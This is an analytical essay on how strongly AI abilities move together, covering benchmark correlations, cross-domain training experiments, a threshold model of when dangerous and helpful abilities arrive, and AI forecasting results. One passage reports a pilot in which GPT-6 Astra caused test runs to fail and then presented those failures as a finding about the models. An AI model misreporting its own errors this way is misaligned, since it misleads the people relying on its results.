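|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | Not available | 79% (3) |
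| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (7) | 92% (8) |
| April to September 2024 | 77% (7) | 80% (7) |
| From September 2024 | Not available | 64% (4) |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers began to use different methods. In the earlier period, they all trained larger models on more data. Later, some emphasized long chains of reasoning, some tuned their models for code, and some adopted designs that use only part of the model for each word. If this is right, how strongly scores move together depends partly on developers' choices, which would count in favour of the contingent world.

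The fall from 92% to 77% is weak evidence for this, however. Krakauer argues that the passage of time cannot explain the fall, because there is almost no trend within a six-month period. But the period with the 92% share lasted 13 months. MATH scores rose by about 34 points a year on average, so models from opposite ends of that period would differ by about 37 points because of their dates alone. This inflates the correlations, as in the invented table, but less so in a shorter period. The average score also rose from 59% to 80%, which left less room for the better models to score above the others on the easier tests.

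The samples are also tiny. With seven models, an observed correlation of 0.7 between two tests is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.95. The 64% share for the latest period is even less informative because it comes from only four models. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of seven models on four benchmarks, the first component still exceeded 64% about one time in 20, and with four models this would happen more often.

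Krakauer also looked for trade-offs between skills by subtracting the first component from the scores, but this subtraction produces negative correlations by itself. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero, and a high remainder on one test has to be balanced by low ones on others. If the remainders vary equally, their average correlation must be about −0.25. Krakauer found an average of −0.24, with seven of the ten correlations negative, and concluded that models gain one skill at the expense of another once general capability is set aside, but the subtraction alone could explain that average.

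MATH and GPQA Diamond remained positively correlated (0.59), as did GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53), which might mean that difficult reasoning and routine execution are partly separate skills. But the leftover correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 to 0.13 between the two middle periods. A real division between skills should be more stable, but with seven models in each period, it is hard to tell whether this one is real.

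### Developers who improve everything at once

A company that sells a general assistant has obvious reasons to improve every skill its customers want. Epoch AI thinks large developers have the money and technical means to keep doing this, as long as they can get suitable training data and enough computing power. Burnham sees no limit in principle to covering every task this way, though progress would be more expensive if skills did not carry over from one task to another.

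Differences between developers are some evidence that they have to work on skills separately. The "Claudiness" component fits Anthropic's emphasis on coding agents, which did not also make Anthropic's models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a similar pattern in Epoch AI's separate indices. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 170 for mathematics, a record at the time, but 164 for software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

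Both models are far ahead of older ones in both subjects, and these gaps are modest on a scale where 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5. A two-point difference between models probably means very little, since two sources differ by that much on the same model. Lee gives Fable 5.1 a general score of 164, and Epoch AI's newsletter of 23 October 2026 gives it 166. Developers' emphasis seems to shift a model's scores in particular subjects by a few points, while general scores vary much more from model to model.

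Burnham gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on practice tasks for particular industries, but this is also ambiguous because varied tasks might improve a model generally.

### Which benchmarks get built

Benchmarks cover only some of the things that a model could do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) notes that makers of benchmarks often limit them to tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the test. If a computer can check the answers to a mathematics or programming problem, researchers can easily use it in a benchmark and developers can easily use it for training. Skills that are difficult to check may be tested and trained less. Scores on popular benchmarks could therefore be highly correlated mainly because the skills that are easy to test are also easy to train.

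Test designers also know what current models can do. Once the best models come close to a perfect score, a test no longer separates them, and researchers replace it with a harder one. If they want the new test to distinguish strong models from weak ones, they will favour tasks on which the strong ones do better, which raises the new test's correlation with existing tests.

Selection can also make readers underestimate how much abilities rise together. Burnham suspects that a benchmark attracts more attention if the top models do badly on it. Such benchmarks will sometimes be unusual ones on which models don't rank in their usual order.

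### Training in one domain and testing in another

Correlations among finished models don't show why their scores rise together, but a researcher can train one model on one subject and measure how its scores on other subjects change. Several experiments from 2025 did this with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to high-scoring answers. If one shared ability underlies the scores, training on any subject that raises that ability should help with all of them.

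In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 5,000 computer-generated logic puzzles and no competition mathematics. Relative to its starting scores, the model improved by 125% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and by 38% on AMC, an easier one. The AIME gain is less dramatic than it sounds, because AIME papers have only 15 questions and small models start with low scores. Logic puzzles and competition problems also both reward careful deduction, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether logic training would improve a skill such as bargaining.

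Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more distant subjects in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They tested mathematics, science, coding, planning and following instructions in more than 20 downloadable models that had been tuned for reasoning. For most of the models that did well in mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other domains. They then trained versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning produced gains that carried over well, whereas training the model to imitate worked solutions often made it lose general skills. Both methods used the same subject, so whether a skill spreads depends partly on the training method.

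In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled 92,000 problems from six domains for reinforcement learning. Scores in mathematics, code and science improved readily when the model trained on other domains, but scores in logic, simulation and questions about tables improved meaningfully only with training in the same domain. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining data, which contains much more mathematics, code and science than material from the other three domains. Reinforcement learning may mostly draw out skills that a model has already partly learned.

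Taken with *Logic-RL*, this suggests that transfer can be stronger in one direction than the other. Logic puzzles helped with mathematics, but practice in other subjects did little for logic. That fits neither a purely deep world, where gains would appear everywhere, nor a purely contingent one, where they would appear only in the trained domain. The models in these experiments had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and larger models might show more transfer. All the tasks also had answers that a program could check, which leaves out much of what forecasters and negotiators do.

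### General scores and real work

Epoch AI has tried a less standard test, giving models its own employees' work. In the October 2026 round, it tested six models on 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. It graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff, and a score of 100% would mean it could safely hand the task over.

Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with 65%, as expected from their similar general scores. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic even after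 being given many examples of Epoch AI's house style. But Epoch AI had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on Epoch AI's work. None of the six met the standard for employees, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

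A high general score therefore does not mean that a model is ready to take over a job. But the ECI only ranks models against one another, and the best of them can fall short of a fixed standard whether the scores reflect one general ability or many separate skills. The uneven performance across types of work points more strongly to separate skills, although work that needs judgement may be harder for every model.

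### Judging research proposals

Benchmarks have also rarely measured the ability to choose good research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers assessed each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence and that involved a difference of at least two points on a five-point scale. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that another researcher's scores would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time.

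The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels, compared with 50% for random guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap with human researchers.

General capability evidently does not guarantee good judgement of research proposals, but the scores cannot show whether the skill TASTE measures is unrelated to the general factor. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases, and almost all the models fell within that range. Their ranking is therefore mostly noise, which would not correlate with scores on other tests. The deep world would produce the same result if the test were too hard for current models, just as a class of seven-year-olds would show no correlation between their scores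 in arithmetic and on a calculus exam.

Fable 5's errors on one type of pair suggest a more specific problem than a lack of ability. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, it was right on only about four of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that in these cases models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question it was given. This bias could produce scores below chance, and better training might remove it without making the model more capable in general.

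A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote very little before answering and could not search the web. More effort might well raise the models' scores, so the test may partly measure how Baig and colleagues ran the models.

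*IdeaTaste* (2026) has a much larger sample, with more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science. It compares AI agents' research ideas with those that human researchers in the same field pursued. The agents fell well short, mainly because they were worse at turning a promising direction into a concrete approach than at finding the direction. In a blinded review, experts also rated the AI proposals below human papers from 2026, with the largest gap in expected success. The proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, so the agents were probably not just proposing good ideas that researchers hadn't reached yet. This is better evidence than TASTE that models' research judgement lags behind that of people. But a skill can be far below human level and still improve in step with general capability. Finding out whether research judgement does would require comparing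 its progress across many models.

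## What a correlation implies about the order of arrival

A correlation between two abilities does not show how good a model has to be at either one before that ability is usable. If experts concluded that a dangerous ability requires a model 20 points stronger than they had thought, every correlation would stay the same, but they would expect the ability to arrive much later.

### A threshold model

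Let a model's level in some ability be

ability = b × G + s

Here G is general capability and s is the model's specific skill. b is how many points the ability rises when general capability rises by one point. It is like a loading, but measured in points instead of standard deviations.

If general capability stands at G₀ today and grows by v points a year, the ability will stand at b × (G₀ + v × t) + s after t years. Setting this equal to the threshold T and solving for t gives

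t = ((T − s) / b − G₀) / v

The term (T − s) / b is the crossing point, the level of general capability at which a model becomes good enough at this particular ability. The helpful ability arrives first if its crossing point is lower than that of the dangerous one. Today's level of general capability and its growth rate are the same for both abilities, so they affect the dates but not their order. Faster progress brings both dates forward and narrows the gap between them.

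If every model has the same specific skills, each ability is an exact straight-line function of G, and the correlation between the two abilities is 1. But they arrive together only if their crossing points coincide. Otherwise, the same ability comes first for every developer. As long as b stays constant, only a change in a threshold or a specific skill can alter that order.

### An invented example

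In this example, general capability starts at 150 and grows by 15 points a year. Both abilities rise point for point with it (b = 1), and specific skills start at zero. The dangerous ability has a threshold of 160, so it arrives after 8 months. The helpful one has a threshold of 165 and arrives after 12 months.

If a developer now adds 6 points to the helpful skill without adding any to the dangerous one, perhaps with special training data or scaffolding, the helpful ability's crossing point falls to 159. The ability then arrives after 7.2 months, a little over three weeks before the dangerous one. Any such boost of more than 5 points would have reversed the order, as would anything that raised the dangerous threshold by more than 5 points, such as better-patched software that only a stronger model could break into.

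These are the arrival times in months, at the original growth rate and at double that rate:

| Growth (points a year) | Dangerous | Helpful, no boost | Helpful, boost ready at the start | Helpful, boost ready after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 | 12 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 30 | 4 | 6 | 3.6 | 6 |

A boost that is ready at the start reverses the order at either speed. A boost that takes 6 months to build does so only at the slower speed. There, general capability is 157.5 when the boost is finished, so the helpful skill jumps to 163.5 and passes 165 five weeks later. At the faster speed, the dangerous ability arrives two months before the boost is finished, and the helpful skill would have arrived that day even without the boost.

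So the growth rate doesn't affect how large the boost must be, but it sets the deadline, which is 8 months in one case and 4 in the other. Waiting for signs of an acceleration before starting work would use up much of the shorter period. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, reliably detecting a doubling of the growth rate took two to three months of capability scores. That would leave one or two months to build the boost.

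### The measured growth rate

The invented rate is close to the real one. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Among non-reasoning models, the top score rose by only 6 points a year. Both figures come from straight lines fitted to the models that set a record on release, 13 with reasoning and 10 without. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the rate changed in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, so the figures depend somewhat on the date the analyst chooses for the change.

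In the example, the speed of progress does not affect which ability arrives first. At 14 points a year, the dangerous ability would arrive after 8.6 months and the helpful one after 12.9, or after 7.7 with the boost. At 6 points a year, the dangerous ability would arrive after 20 months and the helpful one after 30, or after 18 with the boost.

The trend has held up fairly well so far. Epoch AI's line, fitted to records up to June 2026, predicts a score of about 166 for mid-September, when Lee reported 166 for GPT-6 Astra. For 1 January 2027 it predicts 170, with a 90% prediction interval from 166 to 176. That interval spans nearly nine months of progress. This uncertainty matters for predicting when an ability will arrive, but not for predicting which of two abilities will arrive first, because both depend on the same general capability.

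Real progress also comes in steps because models are released one at a time. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 6 points higher than o1-mini had three months earlier. A step that large can cross two thresholds 5 points apart on the same day. But among later record-setting models up to June 2026, the largest step was just over 3 points, from GPT-5.4 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro. With steps of that size, different releases would cross the two thresholds.

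### From correlations to months

The threshold model also gives a rough way to turn a correlation into time. If r is the correlation between a skill and general capability, the typical distance between a model's actual skill and the level that general capability predicts is

residual = spread × √(1 − r²)

where the spread is the standard deviation of the skill among the models. With a spread of 10 points and a correlation of 0.9, the residual is 4.4 points. If the skill rises by 15 points a year, progress covers that distance in about 3.5 months. With a correlation of 0.7, the residual is 7.1 points, or about 5.7 months. The table adds the two measured growth rates.

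| Correlation | Residual (points) | Months at 15 points a year | Months at 14 | Months at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 8.7 |
| 0.7 | 7.1 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 14.3 |
| 0.5 | 8.7 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 17.3 |

Even a correlation of 0.9 allows almost enough variation to reverse the order in the example, where the thresholds were 5 points apart. The variation is larger when we compare two skills directly. If each has a correlation of 0.9 with general capability and they are otherwise unrelated, the typical gap between them is 6.2 points, or 4.9 months at 15 points a year.

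The spread and the correlation have to come from the same group of models. Epoch AI lists nearly 60 models released between January and mid-August 2026, and their general scores have a standard deviation of only about 5 points. In a group whose general capability varies less, the correlation is lower but the residual is still 4.4 points. Combining the 5-point spread with a correlation of 0.9 from a more varied group would wrongly give a residual of 2.2 points.

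Some of the residual is also noise, which doesn't make any ability arrive earlier. If noise makes up half of the residual variance, the real differences in skill are about 3.1 points, or 2.5 months.

Epoch AI's subject indices allow the same conversion for real models. At 14 points a year, Lee's figures imply that GPT-6 Astra is about 3.4 months ahead of its general level in mathematics and 1.7 months behind it in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 is about 2.6 months ahead of its general level in software engineering.

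Gaps this small are hard to measure. The 90% interval on Claude Fable 5's general score, for example, is about 3 points either way. But a gap that recurs in one model after another is probably real. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude models did better in software engineering than their general scores predicted and worse in mathematics, although Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 came within a point of their general scores in mathematics. So a family of models can keep a lead of a few months in one skill for several generations while its deficit in another shrinks.

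The residual describes a typical model, but an ability arrives with the first model to cross the threshold, and that model will often be unusually good at the skill for its general level. In September 2026, different developers held the records in mathematics and software engineering, and both records were above the best general score. A dangerous ability can likewise arrive early because one developer's model happens to be strong in it.

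Another way to express a gap as time is to look up when the leading models had the same score. Epoch AI did this for cybersecurity in October 2026 and found that GLM-5.3, the best model with downloadable weights, scored as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. This method doesn't assume a constant growth rate, but it works only for scores that some model has already reached.

### What a point is worth

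All these conversions assume that a point means the same thing everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI intends this to be true of the ECI, so a rise from 100 to 110 is in theory as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Other quantities need not rise linearly with the ECI. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, 14 points a year means a doubling about every four months, and the 6-point boost in the example would let a model complete tasks a little more than twice as long.

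Benchmark scores are not linear in ECI points either. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale, but different slopes. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, a model's expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 ECI points. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, the same rise takes about 35 points.

By these curves, WeirdML scores reach 20% about 11 points before ARC-AGI scores do, but ARC-AGI scores reach 80% about 11 points before WeirdML scores do. At 14 points a year, each lead lasts about nine months. Even though both curves depend only on general capability, which ability arrives first depends on the score chosen to count as arrival.

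The success rate a use requires might affect the order in which abilities arrive more than any correlation does. An attacker who can try many targets may need a model that succeeds at only 10% of its tasks, while an inspector checking a treaty may need one that succeeds at 90%. On a curve as steep as ARC-AGI's, going from 10% to 90% takes about 21 points, or 18 months at the current rate. If the two jobs were equally difficult, models would be good enough for the attacker about 18 months before they were good enough for the inspector.

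The ECI's equal intervals depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows an S-curve of the same basic shape. A different shape could stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others while ranking the models in much the same way, so the benchmark scores don't guarantee that a point at 160 represents the same amount of ability as a point at 150.

The order of two abilities that nobody is trying to reorder stays the same even if a point on the scale doesn't represent the same improvement everywhere. A threshold of 160 comes before one of 165 on any scale that ranks the models the same way. But when developers boost the later ability to make it arrive first, the order depends on the size of the boost. Suppose the dangerous ability has the threshold of 160, and developers measure a 6-point boost to the other ability on models that score around 150. If the same improvement is worth only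 4 points at 160, the dangerous ability still comes first.

### Uncertain thresholds

Nobody knows where a real threshold lies to within a few points, and it can be hard to tell even whether an existing model has crossed one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's assessment that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the company's "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity but only the lower "High" one in biology and chemistry. Astra has one level of general capability but has reached different stages in different fields, as the threshold model would predict. Mowshowitz thinks Astra probably doesn't deserve the Critical label in biology, but isn't confident of this.

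With this kind of uncertainty, the order can only be predicted as a probability. If each threshold in the example is uncertain by 4 points (one standard deviation), with independent, normally distributed errors, the helpful ability has about a 19% chance of coming first without a boost. The 6-point boost raises this to 57%, and a 90% chance would take a boost of about 12 points. A developer who can't locate either threshold therefore still has good reason to build the boost, but can't rely on it to make the helpful ability arrive first.

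Benchmarks can also misplace a threshold. Models with top ECI scores were not ready for the work Hong gave them, and a forecasting tool that passes every test may likewise need another year of progress before an official can use it. Dangerous abilities may also be harder to use in practice than tests suggest. An error that raises both crossing points by the same amount delays both arrivals without changing their order, but there is no particular reason to expect the errors to be equal.

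### Differences between models and changes over time

The correlations are measured across models, but when an ability arrives depends on how it changes from year to year. The threshold model uses the same b for both, which may be its weakest assumption.

The two can differ slightly even in the simple case. When a skill and general capability have the same spread and a correlation of 0.9, a model that is one point more capable than another is on average 0.9 points better at the skill. If progress over time followed the same slope, the skill would gain 13.5 points a year instead of 15, and the residual of 4.4 points would equal 3.9 months of progress instead of 3.5.

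Larger discrepancies are possible. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tracked progress on four measures. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as earlier ones on the ECI, on the logarithm of METR's time horizon and on an index of mathematics tests. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not concentrated on such tasks. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

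The three measures that sped up largely test programming and mathematics. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much in skills whose results are harder to check. New benchmarks also tend to focus on what new models do well, so part of the ECI's acceleration could come from the choice of tests.

If the dangerous ability in the invented example still rises 15 points a year but the helpful one rises only 6, the helpful ability takes 30 months to arrive, or 18 with the 6-point boost. The dangerous one still takes 8. At 8 months, the helpful ability has reached only 154 without a boost, so it would need a boost of more than 11 points to arrive first. The two abilities could still be highly correlated across models within any one year.

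The separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity can't show whether this is happening. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales each index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. This scaling removes long-term differences in growth rates, though the indices can still show a sudden jump, or a developer whose models go from weak to strong in a subject. To measure how fast forecasting or bargaining improves, researchers need to give models from several years the same test and compare the unscaled scores.

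## How closely forecasting skill follows general capability

Forecasting is the easiest coordination ability to compare with general capability, because researchers have tested many models on it since 2024. The main test, ForecastBench, consists only of questions about future events, so no model can have learned the answers in training.

### How ForecastBench scores a forecast

Market questions on ForecastBench come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people already estimate the answers. A program generates dataset questions by filling in templates from public databases. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a certain date. Market and dataset questions count equally towards the overall score.

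Each answer is a probability, and its *Brier score* is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A model that answers 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a model that always answers 50% gets 0.25.

Luck affects these scores more than it affects scores on a mathematics test. Suppose that every event in a set has a 70% chance of happening. A model that always answers 70% will average 0.21 in the long run, and one that always answers 60% will average 0.22. But after 100 independent questions, the worse model would have the better score about one time in seven. After 500, this would happen less than one time in a hundred.

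Real differences in forecasting skill between models are often nearly as small as the noise in their scores. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared models with prediction markets. The models' Brier scores all fell between 0.18 and 0.22, and their ranking changed with the measure of success. This noise lowers the correlation between forecasting scores and anything else, including general capability.

### The correlations of 2024

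Karger and colleagues tested 17 models. They also gave 200 of the questions to 500 members of the public and to 39 *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.096 and the public's scored 0.121. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122, but only when its prompt included the crowd's forecasts on market questions. Without those forecasts, the best model score was 0.136.

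More capable models tended to forecast better. Brier scores had a correlation of −0.68 with ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and −0.67 with the computing power used in training. (The correlations are negative because a lower Brier score is better.) Each measure explained a little under half of the variation in forecasting scores. The correlation with computing power was barely statistically significant, and its p-value of 0.046 suggests a sample of only about nine models.

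On the fitted line, a rise of 100 Arena points was associated with a 0.03 improvement in Brier score. Karger and colleagues extended the line and predicted that models would match superforecasters at an Arena rating of about 1406, with a 95% interval from 1346 to 1633. Using computing power instead of Arena ratings, they estimated that models would reach that level at 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations, but the top of that interval was almost 900 times the bottom.

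The Arena prediction is hard to test. A model's rating depends on the rivals that voters compare it with, so a rating of 1406 may not represent the same ability in 2026 as in 2024. The prediction also wasn't very precise, since the published equation reaches the superforecasters' score of 0.096 at about 1376 rather than 1406.

### Parity with superforecasters

Later predictions named dates, which made them easier to check. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081, where lower is better. The scores are adjusted for difficulty because the models and the people answered different questions. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. If that trend continued in a straight line, they would match the superforecasters in November 2026,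 with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

Parity came a little sooner than that. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, a month earlier than projected. On market questions, Cassi's system became the first to rank above superforecasters, four months later than projected.

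Being statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters is only weak evidence of equal skill. The p-values for a difference from superforecasters were 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others, so some of these systems could well be slightly worse. The comparison is also indirect, because the superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute warns that extrapolating from their old scores becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

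Good Judgment, which provides superforecasters' predictions to decision-makers, has a commercial reason to doubt the result, but some of its objections are reasonable. Its *Not So Fast* points out that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, depend on the same kind of data as dataset questions. Good Judgment's clients usually ask about new geopolitical situations or risks with little data.

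Good Judgment also suspects that the top systems may be doing little more than combining market prices. In an earlier test, Bastani and colleagues gave GPT-4.5 the market forecasts. Its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with them, and it repeated the market's number exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Copying the market is a sensible way to get a good score, but it shows little about how well a model can forecast questions that no market covers.

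The parity result also applies to complete forecasting systems, which may use search tools, fine-tuning and several models at once. ForecastBench keeps a separate leaderboard for models without such help. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised forecasters and expects them to match top humans by the end of 2026.

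### Bots against professionals

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares people and AI on the same new questions, which avoids the problem of old human scores. In each tournament, a team of the ten best bots competes against ten professional forecasters. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability it gave to the actual outcome and the probability the professionals gave. A score of 0 is a tie. The last column converts the average score back into a ratio of probabilities, but this ratio is only a rough guide because some questions ask for numbers.

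| Tournament | Bot team's score | Bots' probability as a share of the professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

The professionals' lead over the bots in Q2 2025 was very unlikely to be luck, with a p-value of 0.00001 according to Metaculus. By summer 2026 the lead had almost vanished. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935, so that tournament gives essentially no evidence that the professionals were still better as a team. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually.

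Other contests have been similarly close. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August 2026. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now works with one of the companies that make the bots.

Over the whole two years, forecasting improved along with general capability, but over shorter periods the connection is hard to see. The highest ECI score kept rising from late 2024, yet the bot team did worse against the professionals in Q2 2025 than in Q4 2024. The 95% intervals for those two tournaments overlap, so the decline may be noise. Even so, the first four tournaments showed no co-movement, and then the gap between the bots and the professionals closed almost completely in under a year.

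### How much the choice of model matters

In the early Metaculus tournaments, using a frontier model made the largest difference to a bot's score. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which search the news, run one short prompt five times and combine the answers. In Q2 2025, the simple bot using OpenAI's o3 came second out of 96 bots, ahead of nearly all the more elaborate entries. The best simple bot fell to 14th out of 134 in fall 2025 and 18th out of 173 in spring 2026.

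After the fall tournament, Metaculus surveyed 39 bot makers and concluded that scaffolding matters much more once everyone uses a frontier model. General capability could still matter to forecasting skill, but it can explain little of who wins when every competitor uses a model of similar strength.

The simple bots are useful for comparing models because they share a prompt. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.1 came first with 11.3 points, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 8.9, GPT-5.2 with 8.6 and o3 with 8.5. All but o3 ran at high reasoning effort. o3 had won this comparison in Q2 2025, so it had fallen only three places despite nearly a year of newer models. But GPT-5.1's 95% interval ran from 7.2 to 15.5, so 297 questions weren't enough to rank the top four reliably.

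Reasoning effort had a clearer effect. Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher level of effort, and all eight scored better at the higher level. GPT-5.1 gained 6.8 points, more than the gap between first and twelfth place. This is consistent with a general factor, because longer reasoning also helps models with mathematics and programming.

### Direct comparisons with the ECI

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) reports that, across 23 models, ForecastBench scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the ECI, ignoring the sign. This is very close to the 2024 figures for Arena ratings and computing power, and the same as Epoch AI's median correlation between benchmarks from different categories. By this measure, forecasting is about as closely tied to other abilities as mathematics is to coding.

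With only 23 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.86. If it is 0.68, the ECI accounts for 46% of the variation in how models rank at forecasting, and some of the other 54% is noise. If noise made up a fifth of the variance in the forecasting scores, the correlation with real forecasting skill would be 0.68 / √0.8, or 0.76, and the ECI would account for 58% of the variation in that skill.

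A correlation of 0.68 means that a typical model's forecasting skill is about six months ahead of or behind its general capability, assuming the 10-point spread used earlier and the current rate of progress. The gap is smaller once noise is removed.

Lee and colleagues also built a forecasting test that doesn't use real events. They ran games of Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations compete, and gave each model a report on the world at turn 60. The model had to predict, for example, whether a civilization's treasury would exceed a certain amount at a later turn. The models had almost no trouble reading the reports, so their mistakes came from the forecasting. Across 4,655 yes-or-no questions, their scores correlated at 0.48 with the ECI and at 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions.

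The correlation of 0.43 is surprisingly low for two tests of the same skill. ForecastBench scores were more closely related to general capability than to forecasting in the game. If the two tests shared only general capability, the one-factor model would predict a correlation of about 0.68 × 0.48, or 0.33. The actual correlation is only slightly higher, which suggests that little forecasting skill beyond general capability carries over from one test to the other. The samples are too small to rule out a larger shared skill, and the figures come from slightly different sets of models. But most of the variation in scores that the ECI doesn't explain seems to come from luck or from skill at one particular kind of question.

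*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) examined which part of general capability matters most for forecasting. It asked models to predict how much money new ventures would raise, and compared their accuracy with their scores on three benchmarks. Accuracy tracked scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert-level reasoning, more closely than scores on tests of broad knowledge or programming. This result is plausible, but the study presents it as exploratory, and benchmark scores are usually so highly correlated that their effects are hard to separate.

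### Where more capable models forecast worse

All of these correlations come from yes-or-no questions or overall rankings. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that the relationship can reverse when models predict a quantity.

The researchers asked each model for five values, including one that the outcome should have a 90% chance of falling below. They scored the answers with the continuous ranked probability score, which in effect applies the Brier score at every possible threshold and adds up the results. Suppose two models both forecast that a treasury will grow, one to twice its size and the other to a thousand times its size. If it shrinks, they may get the same Brier score on whether it would grow, but the second gets a far worse score on the treasury's size.

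In the table, a positive correlation means that models with a higher ECI score made better forecasts.

| Forecast | Correlation with the ECI |
|---|---|
| Freeciv, 30 turns ahead | +0.67 |
| Freeciv, 210 turns ahead | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Simulated steady growth, then a crash | +0.61 |
| Measles, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| Measles, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| COVID-19 cases | −0.54 |
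| US house prices, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Prices during hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| Recent influenza seasons | +0.14 |

The reversal appears when growth accelerates and then stops. More capable models are better at recognising the acceleration, which helps at first, but they then extend it much too far. Their low estimates barely change, while their high estimates rise with the trend. On yes-or-no questions about the same Freeciv games, the correlation with the ECI was +0.45, so a test like ForecastBench would not reveal the problem.

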